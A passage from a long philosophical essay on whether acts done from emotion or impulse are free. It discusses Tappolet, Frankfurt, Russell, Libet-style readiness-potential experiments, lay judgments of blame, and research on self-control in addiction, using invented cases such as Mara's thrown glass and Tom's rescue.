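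Silva also distinguishes reasons that make an emotion fitting from reasons that merely make it useful. The insult is a reason for Mara to be angry. If anger would frighten her cousin into behaving better, that might be a reason to pretend to be angry, but it would not make anger fitting. Having a reason to be angry also differs from having a reason to throw a glass. Mara's anger may have been an accurate response to the insult, even though throwing the glass was a terrible one. In Tom's case, by contrast, the child's danger was a reason both to feel alarm and to pull the child out of the road.

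This gives another reply to Aristotle, who asked how anyone could disown shameful acts done from passion without disowning the fine ones. Tom's feeling guided him to what he had reason to do, while Mara's guided her only as far as anger. This difference shows that Tom acted better than Mara, but it doesn't show that he acted more freely.

### Jones's monitoring condition

A feeling might be accurate only by chance, so it seems that an agent should have a way to notice when her feelings mislead her. Karen Jones argued in 2003 that someone guided by an emotion responds to reasons only if she would stop relying on the emotion when it was reasonable for her to think it unreliable. Silva quotes Jones's remark that this guidance may remain "virtual", meaning that the agent needn't examine the emotion at the time, as long as she is disposed to examine it when something seems wrong.

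Tom could satisfy this condition in a split second. If alarm had often sent him into the road after paper bags, he would have learned to distrust it. Mara probably doesn't satisfy it. She may have had years of evidence that her temper makes insults seem worse than they are, and she relied on it anyway.

Jones's condition is a plausible account of what it takes for an emotion to guide someone well, but an act can be free without meeting it. If only well-monitored emotions could lead to free acts, people would escape blame by neglecting to monitor theirs, which is much the same difficulty that Sidgwick found in Kant. On the capacity requirement, Mara threw the glass freely if she was able to distrust her temper, whether or not she did so.

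Silva raises a different problem, about Jones's account of rational akrasia. Jones says that an akratic act is rational if it comes from an emotion that the agent monitors properly, and if she would have distrusted her judgment had her monitoring habits been working properly. Huck's habits then seem to be both working and not working. Perhaps Jones could reply that people are often careful about some things and careless about others, and that Huck has good sense about his friends but none about what adults have taught him.

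However, Huck's belief that he ought to turn Jim in seems to give him a reason to distrust his sympathy. Tappolet answers that it is not a proper reason, because the belief is unjustified. Silva doubts that such beliefs are always unjustified, and also that a belief must be justified to cast doubt on a feeling. Huck had heard nothing against slavery from anyone he was taught to respect, so from his point of view he had some grounds for thinking his feelings were wrong. Jones's condition therefore fits Huck less well than she and Tappolet suppose.

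Other philosophers hold stricter views, which Silva calls rationalist accounts. On these accounts, a fact becomes a reason for someone only through reasoning that follows certain norms, so she must be guided by it as a reason and not merely react to it. One such norm is that people should intend to do what they judge they ought to do. Huck broke this norm, so on such an account his lie could hardly count as a response to reasons.

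The implications of this demand for very fast acts are less clear. Tom could say afterwards that he leapt because a child was in danger, and Mara could say that she threw the glass because her cousin had insulted her. If having a reason that one could give afterwards is enough, reasons guided both of them. If the person must have recognised the reason as a reason at the time, by reasoning about it, reasons probably guided neither. Making this stricter demand a condition of free action would therefore bring back the exercise requirement, and Tom would again lose credit for the rescue.

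### Self-control without better judgment

Tappolet uses Huck to solve her puzzle about how akratic acts can be free if free agency requires self-control. In *Self-control and Akrasia* she rejects the claim that self-control excludes akrasia. She points out that an akratic act is by definition only an act against the agent's better judgment. It is a failure of *self*-control only if that judgment represents the agent's self, as premise 2 of the argument about emotion and impulse assumes.

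She then adopts Jeanette Kennett's distinction between two kinds of self-control. Intentional self-control is the capacity to do what one intends, which Austin's diner shows when he calmly takes his second portion of ice cream. Normative self-control is the capacity to bring one's actions into line with one's self. Tappolet takes this to mean governing oneself by one's reasons, and she argues that Huck shows it because his feelings led him to respond to his reasons better than his judgment would have.

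Tappolet's account explains how Huck can be akratic, free and in control of himself. It does not explain how people act freely when they go against their judgment and do something worse, and these are the people we usually want to blame. When Ulysses jumps overboard to join the Sirens, no reason that his judgment overlooked supports the jump, so he does not show normative self-control. He does show intentional self-control, but so does Frankfurt's willing addict, whose craving is irresistible. If Ulysses jumped freely and the unwilling addict does not act freely, the difference is probably that Ulysses could have followed his reasons. Tappolet therefore still needs the capacity requirement for most akratic acts.

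Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, separates self-control from better judgment. He defines it as whatever someone does to keep her behaviour in line with her intention when another motive competes with it, whether or not she thinks that what she intends is best. In one of his examples, taken from Alfred Mele, a boy called Bruce joins his friends in breaking into a house although he judges that he shouldn't. Bruce is frightened and has to control himself to go through with it.

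Mele replied that Bruce may also value toughness, so controlling his fear still serves something he ranks highly. Koi answers that with enough imagination we can redescribe any case as self-control or as a failure of it. A dieter who refuses cake, for example, may really value the cake more and be giving in to social pressure to be thin. We would then have to settle what people most deeply value before we could say whether they had controlled themselves. Koi's definition avoids this, which is a considerable advantage.

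Another of his examples resembles Mara's dinner. Joanna's husband has invited his racist cousin for the holidays, and she wants to yell at her husband. She thinks it would be bad to hurt him but also that he deserves it, and she can't decide which matters more. She holds back anyway, without ever being sure she was right to. If Joanna can do this, Mara did not need to work out whether her cousin deserved to have the glass thrown at them before she could keep hold of it. She needed only an intention not to throw things at people, which she may have had for years.

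In Koi's sense, Huck exercises self-control when he paddles towards the shore, feeling sick and telling himself that he has to go through with it, and he loses self-control when he lies. Tappolet says that he shows self-control in lying. Koi and Tappolet don't really disagree about Huck, since they use "self-control" for two different abilities.

Koi's sense is a bigger problem for the tradition, which treats rational choice and impulse control as the same thing. Suppose Mara judged that the letter was wrong and kept stopping out of pity for her cousin as she wrote, but forced herself to finish. She would have controlled her impulses very well, but acted less rationally and more cruelly than if she had given in to them.

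### Frankfurt on love

Huck says that the words would not come, and perhaps he was unable to betray Jim. In essays from 1982 onwards, Harry Frankfurt argued that this kind of inability need not make an act any less one's own. He described a mother who concludes, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds that she can't bring herself to do it, even though she hasn't reconsidered the question.

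Frankfurt called this "volitional necessity". Neither the mother nor the unwilling addict can do otherwise, but the addict wants to be rid of his craving, whereas the mother does not want to weaken the love that keeps her from giving up her child. So keeping the child is unavoidable for her, yet fully her own act.

If Tom cares about children so much that he could not have stayed on the pavement, Frankfurt can say that the leap was entirely Tom's own. Wolf also gives Tom credit, but because he acted for a good reason. Now suppose Mara hates her cousin so much that she can't refrain from posting the letter, and she would not want to hate him any less. Wolf would have to ask whether Mara could see and follow the reasons against posting it. On Frankfurt's view the letter is Mara's own whether or not she could, which fits our sense that wholehearted hatred is no excuse.

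But an emotion can be wholly a person's own without showing her what she should do. The mother in Bennett's example might stand by her love just as firmly if it left her unable to hand her sick child to the doctor, and the child would suffer. This is consistent with Frankfurt's view, because he thought that love gives us reasons and did not claim that it detects reasons we already had. He therefore explains how an emotional act can belong to the agent, but he doesn't support McIntyre and Arpaly's claim that emotion can correct her judgment.

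### Does responsibility require emotion?

Another question is whether someone who had no moral emotions could be responsible for anything. In a 1962 essay, P. F. Strawson argued that we should understand responsibility through feelings such as resentment and gratitude. R. Jay Wallace agreed that holding people responsible involves such feelings, but he thought a responsible person needs only the powers of reflective self-control, not the capacity to have those feelings.

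Russell (2004), in *Responsibility and the Condition of Moral Sense*, argues that a person who can't feel moral emotions is worse at grasping moral reasons and acting on them. He compares two invented people, Jill and Jack. Jill is intelligent but has never felt fear. She can identify dangers and predict how other people will react to them, but nothing strikes her as frightening, so dangers don't stand out for her as they do for everyone else. Jack is just as intelligent but has never felt guilt, shame or resentment. He knows the moral rules and what happens to people who break them.

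Jack can want to avoid punishment and the unpleasant effects of other people's anger, but when someone blames him, he can't come to share that person's feelings about what he did. He therefore misses what Russell calls a feedback loop. Most people feel guilty when they see that they have hurt someone, and the guilt makes them notice how much the harm matters. Jack also lacked this guilt as a child, when people normally learn moral rules partly by learning to feel bad about breaking them. Russell concludes that Jack is not fully responsible.

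Ishtiyaque Haji denied that a person who can't hold herself or others responsible must have less freedom or control. He seems right that Jack could follow the rules if he paid attention, just as Jill can learn to keep away from cliffs. But following them would be harder for Jack, and he would often fail to notice what other people see at once. Russell's argument therefore gives clearer support for reducing Jack's responsibility than for removing it.

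Russell's condition doesn't require people to feel anything when they act. Mara wrote the letter calmly and may have felt no guilt about it until much later, but she meets the condition because she is capable of guilt. Russell requires a capacity for emotion, much as Wallace and others require a capacity for reason.

### Psychopaths

Psychopaths come closest to Jack in real life. They typically lack empathy and remorse, and many are also manipulative and impulsive. Russell points out that defenders of reasons-responsiveness often exempt psychopaths from responsibility because they consider psychopaths' rational self-control impaired, but do not explain how this impairment relates to the lack of moral feeling. He thinks the lack of moral feeling is its main cause.

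Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, offers experimental evidence for a similar conclusion. He accepts that psychopaths' acts express their characters, but asks whether psychopaths are accountable, meaning that it is appropriate to blame and punish them. In many places the law excuses a defendant who, because of a mental disorder, could not appreciate that his act was wrong. A psychopath can say that murder is wrong, but he may be repeating what other people say.

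Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators therefore tested prisoners' automatic reactions. In most people, a word such as "murder" prompts a negative response in less than a second, before they can control it. Prisoners who scored low on psychopathy showed this response, but it was much weaker or absent in those who scored high. The high scorers still reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths do not appreciate moral wrongs. He thinks courts should find them not guilty by reason of insanity, or on a similar ground, and confine them securely for treatment.

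The results suggest that psychopaths lack something and are not just pretending to have a normal conscience. It is less certain that they cannot appreciate that murder is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong modelled his tests on research into implicit bias, which finds that many people who believe in racial equality have automatic reactions that conflict with it. We don't usually conclude that these people can't appreciate why racism is wrong. If their automatic reactions aren't the whole of their moral understanding, a psychopath who lacks such reactions may still have some moral understanding. Holton notes that when psychopaths do show moral motivation, they seem to rely rigidly on rules they have learned. Such rules are a poor substitute for a conscience, but they may keep some psychopaths from hurting people.

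Suppose a psychopath had written the letter to Mara's cousin. She took a week over it, felt no anger and chose every word to get the effect she wanted. If free will required only calm deliberation and impulse control, she would be at least as responsible as Mara. Russell would say she is less responsible, and Sinnott-Armstrong would say she is not accountable, because unlike Mara, she can't feel that it was wrong to hurt him.

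## Experiments on fast choices and on how people judge them, 1983 to 2026

Under the capacity requirement, Mara threw the glass freely only if she was able to stop herself in the second or so after the insult. Experiments can help show whether people are able to do that. For more than forty years, scientists have tried to measure how much time a person has between becoming aware that she is about to act and the act itself.

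### Libet's clock

The American physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 1983. Participants watched a spot circle a clock-like dial and moved a hand slightly whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and the researchers averaged the recordings from many movements.

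These averages show electrical activity, called the readiness potential, building up slowly before a movement. According to Frith and Haggard (2018), in *Volition and the Brain*, this activity began 635 milliseconds before the movement on average, whereas participants felt the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet argued that the conscious urge could not have started the process that led to the movement, because causes come before their effects. *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* quotes his suggestion that the findings might apply to all consciously intended acts, and even to responsibility.

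Libet left open the possibility of free will. He wrote in the 1983 paper, as quoted by the Society of Catholic Scientists, that a conscious "veto" could still stop the movement. *Free will beyond confusion* (2026) gives the example of someone who feels a desire to pour a glass of juice over another person's sweater but doesn't. On Libet's view, Mara's brain may have begun the throw before she knew about it, but she had perhaps a fifth of a second to stop it. Her freedom would then lie in her power to control an impulse, whether or not she used that power.

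In 2013 Elisa Filevich and colleagues found that brain activity also predicts people's decisions to hold back. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a free veto must have no earlier causes in the brain. Compatibilists don't require this, and a veto with such causes in Mara's brain would have protected her cousin just as well.

It is less clear what a pointless hand movement can teach us about acts that matter. *Free will and neurosurgical resections of the supplementary motor area* compares it to someone's step on the way to a morning meeting. If you asked him when he decided to take that step, he might say it was when he woke up and didn't call in sick. Libet's participants had similarly agreed beforehand to keep moving their hands. The clock showed when they felt the urge to carry out one small part of that plan, which is not obviously when they decided to do it.

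### Do impulsive people have less time to stop?

If free will depends on a last-moment veto, people who have less time for one may have less free will. Caspar and Cleeremans (2015), in *"Free will": are we all equal?*, tested whether impulsive people have less time. They recruited 100 participants and analysed the results of 72, whose average age was 22. A week before the experiment, the participants filled in the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale, a questionnaire about attention, planning and acting on the spur of the moment. In the experiment, each participant watched a moving spot and pressed a key 100 times, whenever they felt the urge. They reported when they had decided to press in half the trials, and when they had pressed in the other half.

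On average, participants placed the decision 168 milliseconds before the key press. This interval tended to be shorter for more impulsive participants, but the correlation was 0.257, so impulsivity scores accounted for only about 7% of the variation in timing. Participants also thought they had pressed the key 60 milliseconds earlier than they had, but this error did not vary reliably with impulsivity, so impulsive people were probably not just worse at reading the clock.

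The result is fragile because Caspar and Cleeremans tested many correlations, and a few were likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the correlation with the attention questions, at 0.386, was still significant. Those questions measure how well people concentrate on a task. Perhaps people who are easily distracted notice their urges later, in which case the result is weak evidence of how well they can resist them.

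Quartz began its article by saying that impulsive people have less time between awareness and action, as the paper found. Further down, it mistakenly said that they have less time between the start of the brain activity and awareness. The readiness potential began at about the same time in people who reported early decisions and in people who reported late ones, so later awareness makes that interval longer.

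Cleeremans told Quartz that the more impulsive participants had less chance than others to change an action once it had started. The evidence from patients that he and Caspar cite is mixed. In one study of young people with tic disorders, those who could still suppress their tics reported a longer delay between intention and movement. In another, patients with damage to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, reported an intention only 55 milliseconds before they moved, compared with 240 milliseconds for healthy people. These patients did not mention any difficulty controlling their actions.

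A short interval in the laboratory may also make little difference to what people do elsewhere. Overmeyer, Kräplin and colleagues (2026), in *The association between the error-related negativity and self-control*, gave the Barratt scale to 221 people and questioned them by smartphone eight times a day for a week. Each time, participants said whether they had felt a desire in the past hour, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with their goals and whether they had acted on it. Impulsive participants were no more likely than others to act on their desires. Participants who scored high for compulsivity, measured by a questionnaire about obsessive-compulsive symptoms, were more likely to do so.

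The estimate was imprecise and the study excluded people with several serious disorders, so impulsivity may still have an effect. Most everyday desires also leave more time for thought than an insult does. Still, a week of ordinary temptations is a natural place to look for evidence that impulsive people have much less control over what they do.

### What the readiness potential measures

Libet assumed that the readiness potential begins when the brain starts to initiate a movement. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the potential may largely reflect random fluctuations. In their model, activity in the brain's movement system drifts up and down. When a person has no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another, they move when this activity happens to cross a threshold. Researchers average only the stretches of activity that ended in a movement. Those stretches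 all end at the threshold, so their average rises towards it even though each one drifted up and down.

Share prices can produce the same effect. Suppose someone finds a hundred shares whose prices moved at random until they reached £50, and averages their prices over the month before they reached it. The average will climb steadily, even though nothing at the start of the month ensured that any of them would reach £50.

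Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, tested whether the early part of the readiness potential reflects awareness of preparing to move. They asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they liked. On some trials a tone sounded at a random moment before they pressed, and they then had to keep still and say whether they had already been preparing to move. On about a quarter of these trials they pressed the key within a fifth of a second of the tone, probably because the tone came too late for them to stop.

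The researchers analysed the brain recordings of the 20 students who had a visible readiness potential. When the students managed to keep still, their brain activity just before the tone was much the same whether or not they said they had been preparing. The data were about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. A readiness potential did appear before the key presses the students failed to stop. When the researchers combined these trials with those on which students said they had been preparing, the readiness potential seemed to accompany awareness, which may explain why some earlier studies had linked the two.

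Gavenas and colleagues simulated several models of how people start a movement and report on it. In the model that fitted best, activity drifts randomly, and people's reports depend on whether it rises or falls just after the tone. If that model is correct, participants may work out whether they were preparing to move only when the tone makes them check. Their reports might instead depend on another brain signal. The researchers found one candidate, a drop in a rhythm over the motor cortex, but only one of their two statistical methods supported it.

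If Schurger's model is right, Libet's experiment gives no good reason to think that the brain decides half a second before the person does. That would remove a well-known argument that conscious intentions don't cause movements, though it wouldn't prove that they do. Frith and Haggard suggest that people may use random fluctuations when they try to act spontaneously.

The model also makes Caspar and Cleeremans's result harder to interpret, since no particular moment marks the start of preparation. They argue that the fluctuations can't be entirely random, because the time at which people become aware of an intention seems to be related to how they behave. They cite earlier studies, including those of patients with tics and with parietal damage, in which this time differed between people. But the drift within any one person could still be random even if people differ from one another. The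 reported times are also a problem, because people seem to work out when they decided partly from what happens afterwards. William Banks and Eve Isham played a tone up to 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button, and found that the later the tone came, the later people thought they had decided.

The figures also raise a doubt about the veto. Gavenas and colleagues cite a study that put the point of no return about 200 milliseconds before a movement, while Caspar and Cleeremans's participants reported deciding 168 milliseconds before. If both figures are accurate, the average participant became aware of the decision too late to cancel it, whether or not she was impulsive. But researchers find the point of no return by giving people a signal to stop, which takes time to notice, so someone who changes her own mind might be able to stop a little later. The reported times are also too unreliable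 to show whether Mara had a fifth of a second to stop or no time at all.

### Studying inhibition and attention instead

In *Free will beyond spontaneous volition*, Bayne, Koi and Gavenas discuss what scientists might study instead of spontaneous finger movements. Koi and Gavenas argue that free will mainly requires control, which people exercise when they inhibit a response or deliberately direct their attention. Both processes involve consciousness and are part of self-control. This approach seems better suited to Mara's case, because someone who presses a key at a random moment has no temptation to resist, whereas Mara needed to keep her arm still or think about how a glass could injure a face.

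These abilities will be hard to measure. Koi points out in *Attention and self-control* that people's scores on laboratory tests of inhibition vary from one occasion to the next and predict little about their self-control outside the laboratory. A calm student who fails to stop a key press may still be able to stay quiet in a family quarrel.

Koi also argues that self-control begins with an unintentional step. Before Mara can hold herself back, her brain has to detect a conflict between what she is about to do and what she intends. Because she can't decide to detect it at that moment, she can only make detection more likely beforehand, perhaps by asking her sister to touch her arm whenever their cousin starts to needle her.

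If Koi is right, Mara might have failed in one of two ways. She might have noticed the conflict and thrown the glass anyway, in which case her self-control had a chance to work. Or she might not have noticed it until the glass had left her hand, which would make her like Smith's Blanking John, who could have found the answer but didn't think of it. Smith and Hieronymi would disagree about whether she is blameworthy just because she could have noticed the conflict. The experiments make that disagreement more precise but don't settle it.

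### Fast choices that are not reflexes

Even if Mara never thought about whether to throw the glass, her throw may not have been a reflex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which the mind constantly estimates the value of its options, given the person's aims, and chooses between them very quickly. Sripada's 2025 paper *The valuationist model of human agent architecture* defends a theory of this kind. On this view, spontaneous acts result from rapid decisions, even though they may feel automatic.

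The encyclopedia applies the theory to a case that Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas described in 2020. Randy promises Al that he will buy bourbon on his way to the office. He starts thinking about a paper he is writing, passes the shop, and remembers the bourbon only when he arrives. He never decided to break his promise, but most people would still expect him to apologise.

A psychological model may explain what went wrong. In this model, the brain scores each thing a person could attend to by how valuable attending to it would be, and the person attends to whatever scores highest. Suppose that when Randy leaves home, his paper scores 8 and the bourbon scores 3, so it makes sense for him to think about the paper. When he reaches the shop, the bourbon's score should rise to 9, because this is his chance to buy it. But it stays at 3, so he keeps thinking about the paper.

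One argument for blaming Randy is that this system usually responds to reasons. It learns from experience, and on most days it would have reminded him at the right moment. If control means having a mechanism that responds to reasons, Randy had control of his attention and is responsible for forgetting. This is roughly Murray and Vargas's view.

Someone who wants to excuse Randy can use the same evidence. He had no access to the process that produced the scores, and it gave him a wrong one. He was in effect ignorant of what, by his own standards, mattered most at that moment. He therefore fails the knowledge condition on responsibility, unless his ignorance was his own fault. We can't use the science to decide between these two views, because it explains how the system works but not whether responsibility depends on the system's general reliability or on what it did that morning.

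The excuse is more plausible for Randy than for Mara, because he didn't realise he was passing up the bourbon, whereas she knew she was throwing a glass at a man. At most, her mind valued revenge too highly for a second. If that counted as ignorance, almost anyone who gave in to a temptation could use the same excuse, and we would be back to Socrates' view that nobody does wrong willingly. The excuse also depends on what she cares about. If she really doesn't mind injuring her cousin, her mind valued revenge accurately by her own standards, and she made no mistake that could excuse her.

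The theory also suggests how Tom could have responded to a reason without deliberating. If his mind rapidly gave saving the child a much higher value than staying safe, his leap was such a response. This is another reason to doubt premise 3 of the argument about emotion and impulse, which holds that impulse bypasses a person's power to reason. But much of the evidence comes from experiments on how people direct their eyes and attention to objects on a screen, and it may not apply to actions as different as a rescue or throwing a glass.

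### How people judge impulsive acts

The argument about emotion and impulse applies equally to good and bad impulses. If anger makes Mara's throw unfree, then compassion makes Tom's rescue unfree too. Most people don't judge impulsive acts this way.

For a 2003 paper, David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Peter Salovey gave people short stories about a man who acted either on an overwhelming impulse or calmly and deliberately. In one story he smashes the window of a car parked too close to his own. In another he gives a homeless man his only jacket, although it is freezing. People blamed him less for breaking the window if he acted from uncontrollable anger, but they did not praise him less for giving away the jacket if he acted from uncontrollable sympathy. Botting (2014) describes the same asymmetry in *Reactive Commitments*, when discussing the philosopher Dana Nelkin's survey of such findings.

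Pizarro and colleagues explained this by proposing that people assume the man would be glad to be moved by sympathy but would rather not be moved by anger. This is very close to Frankfurt's distinction between desires a person endorses and desires she disowns. If this explanation is right, people may be using the same rule for praise and blame, on which an impulse counts less if the person rejects it, and assuming that others reject their bad impulses. They should then blame Mara more if they learn that she is proud of her temper.

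Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and Pizarro found in 2013 that acting fast can also make a bad act look worse. In one of their two experiments, people judged two men who had each found a wallet full of cash in a supermarket car park. One man decided quickly what to do, and the other decided only after long, careful thought. People thought worse of the quick man when both kept the money, and better of him when both did the right thing. They took his quick decision as a sign that he had no doubts.

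This can be reconciled with the earlier finding because the man who smashes the window has lost control of himself, while the man who quickly pockets the cash has not. Speed alone doesn't seem to excuse anyone. If Mara threw the glass because rage overwhelmed her, people will probably blame her less. If she threw it at once because she had no qualms about hurting her cousin, they will probably think worse of her than if she had hesitated. Critcher and colleagues also asked mainly about the men's moral character, which, as in Hume's account of hasty acts, differs from how much control they had.

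In 2015, George Newman, Julian De Freitas and Joshua Knobe offered a broader explanation of the difference between praise and blame. In five experiments that reused materials from earlier studies, they found that people tend to believe everyone has a "true self" that is morally good. People therefore see a good impulse as coming from who the person really is, and a bad one as coming from something else. This belief helped to explain why they gave full credit for impulsive good deeds but reduced the blame for impulsive bad ones.

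These people accept something like premise 1, that a free act comes from the agent herself, but reject premise 2, because they don't identify the agent with her reason. In a 2014 study by Newman, Knobe and Paul Bloom, participants read about Mark, a Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say the attraction was part of his true self. So whether people see an impulse or a considered belief as the real person depends partly on which one they approve of.

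This makes it harder to use the true self to decide who acts freely. Mark's psychology is the same whoever reads about him. If a liberal and a conservative disagree about which part of him is the real one because they disagree about sexual morality, at least one of them is not learning anything about Mark. Wolf also treats good and bad acts differently, but she bases the difference on what the agent is able to do, and her view doesn't require that everyone have a virtuous self.

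### What people mean by free will

In 2010 Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle asked participants directly what it means to have free will. Most described it as choosing what one wants, free from internal or external constraints. The researchers found no sign that people thought free choices must be uncaused or come from an immaterial soul. On this view, anger might count as an internal constraint, but calm deliberation was not part of the core idea.

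People's general beliefs about free will may have little effect on whom they blame. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) tried to weaken participants' belief in free will in six different ways and found no effect on their judgments of blame or wrongness. In another study, they varied how much ability to choose a particular person seemed to have, and this strongly affected blame. So Mara's family would probably judge her differently if they were convinced that she was unable to choose at that moment, but might not if they were convinced only that nobody has free will.

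People don't seem to think a choice has to be thoughtful to be free. Some earlier studies found that people see more freedom in arbitrary decisions than in deliberate ones. In *Diverging lay intuitions about concepts related to free will*, Gavenas, Hieronymi and Maoz ran two studies and found that people attributed high levels of free will, freedom and control to both. This is evidence against the exercise requirement as an account of what people ordinarily mean. But an arbitrary choice between similar things differs from an act of rage, so someone can think that a shopper freely picks one of two identical tins of soup and still doubt that Mara freely threw the glass.

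### What these judgments can and cannot prove

Even if everyone agreed that Mara was less to blame for the glass than for the letter, they could be wrong. Surveys show when people hold someone responsible. Botting distinguishes this from what makes someone responsible, because the signs by which we usually recognise a thing may not be what makes it that thing. We can draw conclusions about responsibility from a survey only if we assume that people's judgments are mostly correct, and other findings cast some doubt on that.

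Knobe wrote two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, the chairman approves a new programme to make money and says he doesn't care at all that it will harm the environment. Most people say that he is to blame for the harm and that he caused it intentionally. In the second, he approves a programme for the same reason and cares just as little that it will help the environment. Most people say that he deserves no praise and did not help intentionally.

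Botting points out that this doesn't prove people use two different standards of responsibility. They may apply one standard, that a person must act intentionally, but be inconsistent about what counts as intentional. Or perhaps they are not making a mistake, since a person can earn blame by not caring about doing harm but can't earn praise by not caring about doing good. Deciding whether the result shows bias or good sense requires a further argument about responsibility.

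Other inconsistencies are harder to defend. People are more willing to hold someone responsible when they read a detailed story than when they consider the question in the abstract. They also judge a drunk driver more harshly if he hits someone than if he drives the same way and, by luck, hits no one. So people may also blame Mara more if the glass cuts her cousin's face than if it hits the wall, even though she had the same control over her arm in both cases.

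Still, philosophers have used ordinary judgments to shift the burden of proof in the debate over free will, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Someone who says that Tom deserves no credit because he didn't deliberate disagrees with what most people think about impulsive good deeds, and needs a good argument for it. Showing that Mara was helpless requires evidence about what she could have done while she was that angry, which a survey of other people's opinions can't provide.

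## Addiction, personality disorder and ADHD

We can learn little from Mara's single throw about whether she could have stopped. Researchers can gather more evidence about people whose self-control is weak for years, because they can offer them a reason to hold back and see whether they do, or count how often they try to change and fail. We can therefore apply the capacity requirement to real people with addiction, personality disorder or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

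### Can people with addictions refuse drugs?

Philosophers often use addiction as their standard example of compulsion. Frankfurt's hypothetical unwilling addict always fights his craving and always loses. Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has also worked as a clinician, describes a medical version of the same idea in *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction* (2017). According to this version, called the disease model, repeated drug use changes the brain until the desire for the drug becomes irresistible. Pickard thinks the evidence is against it.

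Some of this evidence comes from experiments in which drug users choose between a drug and something else. Hart (2000), in *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans*, studied six experienced cocaine smokers as inpatients. In each of eight sessions, they sampled a dose of up to 50 milligrams and received a $5 voucher, then chose between the two five times. They took more cocaine when the dose was larger, and less when the voucher was for money rather than merchandise.

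Kirkpatrick, Gunderson and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of intranasal methamphetamine and d-amphetamine self-administration by humans*, studied 13 men who used methamphetamine about nine days a month. The men snorted methamphetamine, the closely related d-amphetamine, or a placebo, and received either $5 or $20. The next day they had ten chances to earn a tenth of either that dose or that money. The seven men in the $5 group chose the drug 41% of the time, and the six in the $20 group chose it 17% of the time.

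They earned each choice by pressing a mouse button. The first choice of either option took 50 presses, and the number rose each time they chose that option again, up to 2,800. A man who only wanted to finish quickly would therefore have chosen the drug five times and the money five times, which took 3,100 presses in all. Choosing the same option every time took 11,550. The 41% is close to what such a man would do, so we can learn little about craving from it. The 17% is more informative, because those men did extra work to get money instead of the drug.

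However, only three of the 13 men met the criteria for dependence, and none was seeking treatment. They may have been able to turn down methamphetamine because most of them weren't addicted to it. *Development of a translational model to screen medications* partly answers this worry, because its eight participants had diagnosed cocaine use disorder. They chose between intravenous cocaine and one cent, $1 or $3, and their choices also varied systematically with the dose and the amount of money.

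Evidence from outside the laboratory is similar. Pickard cites large surveys in which most people with addictions stop without treatment by their early thirties, as they find jobs and have children. Some users deliberately go through withdrawal to lower their tolerance, so that the drug will cost them less afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many people with addictions manage to abstain for days or weeks at a time. People asked to rate the strength of their desires for drugs usually give moderate ratings and almost never the highest one.

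The ratings are the weakest part of this case, since how strong a desire feels may not show how hard it is to resist. The experiments are limited too, because an offer of $20 gives a man something else to think about, which may weaken his craving, much as the sight of a baby might startle Mara out of her anger. The experiments show that craving doesn't always lead to drug use, which refutes the claim that it is literally irresistible. They don't show that the same man could refuse the drug at home on a bad evening, with no money on offer.

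### Relapse and distorted thoughts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bennett Foddy, Julian Savulescu and others hold that even heavy drug users choose to take drugs rationally and with full control. The encyclopedia objects that people with addictions typically try to quit, succeed for a few days or weeks, relapse, and repeat the cycle several times. They also spend a great deal of time and money on counselling, meetings and demanding drug treatments, which would be strange if they could simply stop. Burdman (2024) notes in *Two Problems about Moral Responsibility in the Context of Addiction* that some people with severe alcoholism take a medication that makes them violently ill if they drink, and many of them drink anyway.

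Foddy and Savulescu might reply that on Monday such a person preferred to stay sober, on Friday she preferred to drink, and she was in full control on both days. This is hard to disprove for any one relapse, because people do change their minds. It is less convincing when someone has gone back and forth a dozen times and takes a drug on Monday to stop herself from drinking on Friday, because she evidently doesn't regard her Friday preference as a reasonable change of mind.

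Many philosophers therefore say that addictive desires are resistible but very hard to resist. The encyclopedia points out that getting up early for work and changing a dirty nappy are also hard, but that we don't excuse people who fail to do them. Withdrawal pains can't explain the special difficulty either. Burdman notes that some addictions involve little or no withdrawal, and that when it does occur, it usually ends long before the danger of relapse does.

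In 2021 Chandra Sripada, whose account of willpower divided the mind into two systems, proposed instead that many people with addictions have distorted automatic thoughts. They see themselves as inadequate and the future as bleak, and they overestimate the relief the drug would bring. They can recognise and correct such thoughts, but not reliably, and when they fail they use the drug. On this view, they have impaired control over the thoughts that lead them to want the drug, not directly over the desire.

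This could produce both abstinence and relapse. Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman who has given up drinking has ten such thoughts a day, corrects 99 out of 100, and drinks whenever she fails to correct one. If each success or failure is independent of the others, then even with this success rate her chance of staying sober is about 90% for a day, 50% for a week and 5% for a month.

This makes the capacity requirement harder to apply. She was able to correct the particular thought that led her to drink and, like Smith's Blanking John, happened not to. Yet she was very nearly unable to stay sober for a month. Suppose her brother also corrects 99 out of 100 such thoughts, but has only one a month. He will probably stay sober for years, but only because he needs self-control less often, so it would be unfair to conclude that he has more of it.

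The example also suggests that people with addictions might have much the same kind of mind as everyone else. In *The Addict in Us all*, Dill and Holton (2014) reach that conclusion for a different reason. They argue that addictive desires are the same in nature as many ordinary ones, but that people acquire them differently, which affects how strong they are.

Sripada's proposal explains the pattern of relapse better than either extreme view. But it requires the thoughts to be distorted, and some may be accurate. Pickard notes that addiction is more common among people who are poor or suffered abuse as children, and an unemployed man who thinks his prospects are bleak may be right. The proposal also fits some drinkers less well than others. A man who drinks after taking the medication may overestimate the relief he will get, but he largely knows what will happen next.

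### How much control on a particular evening?

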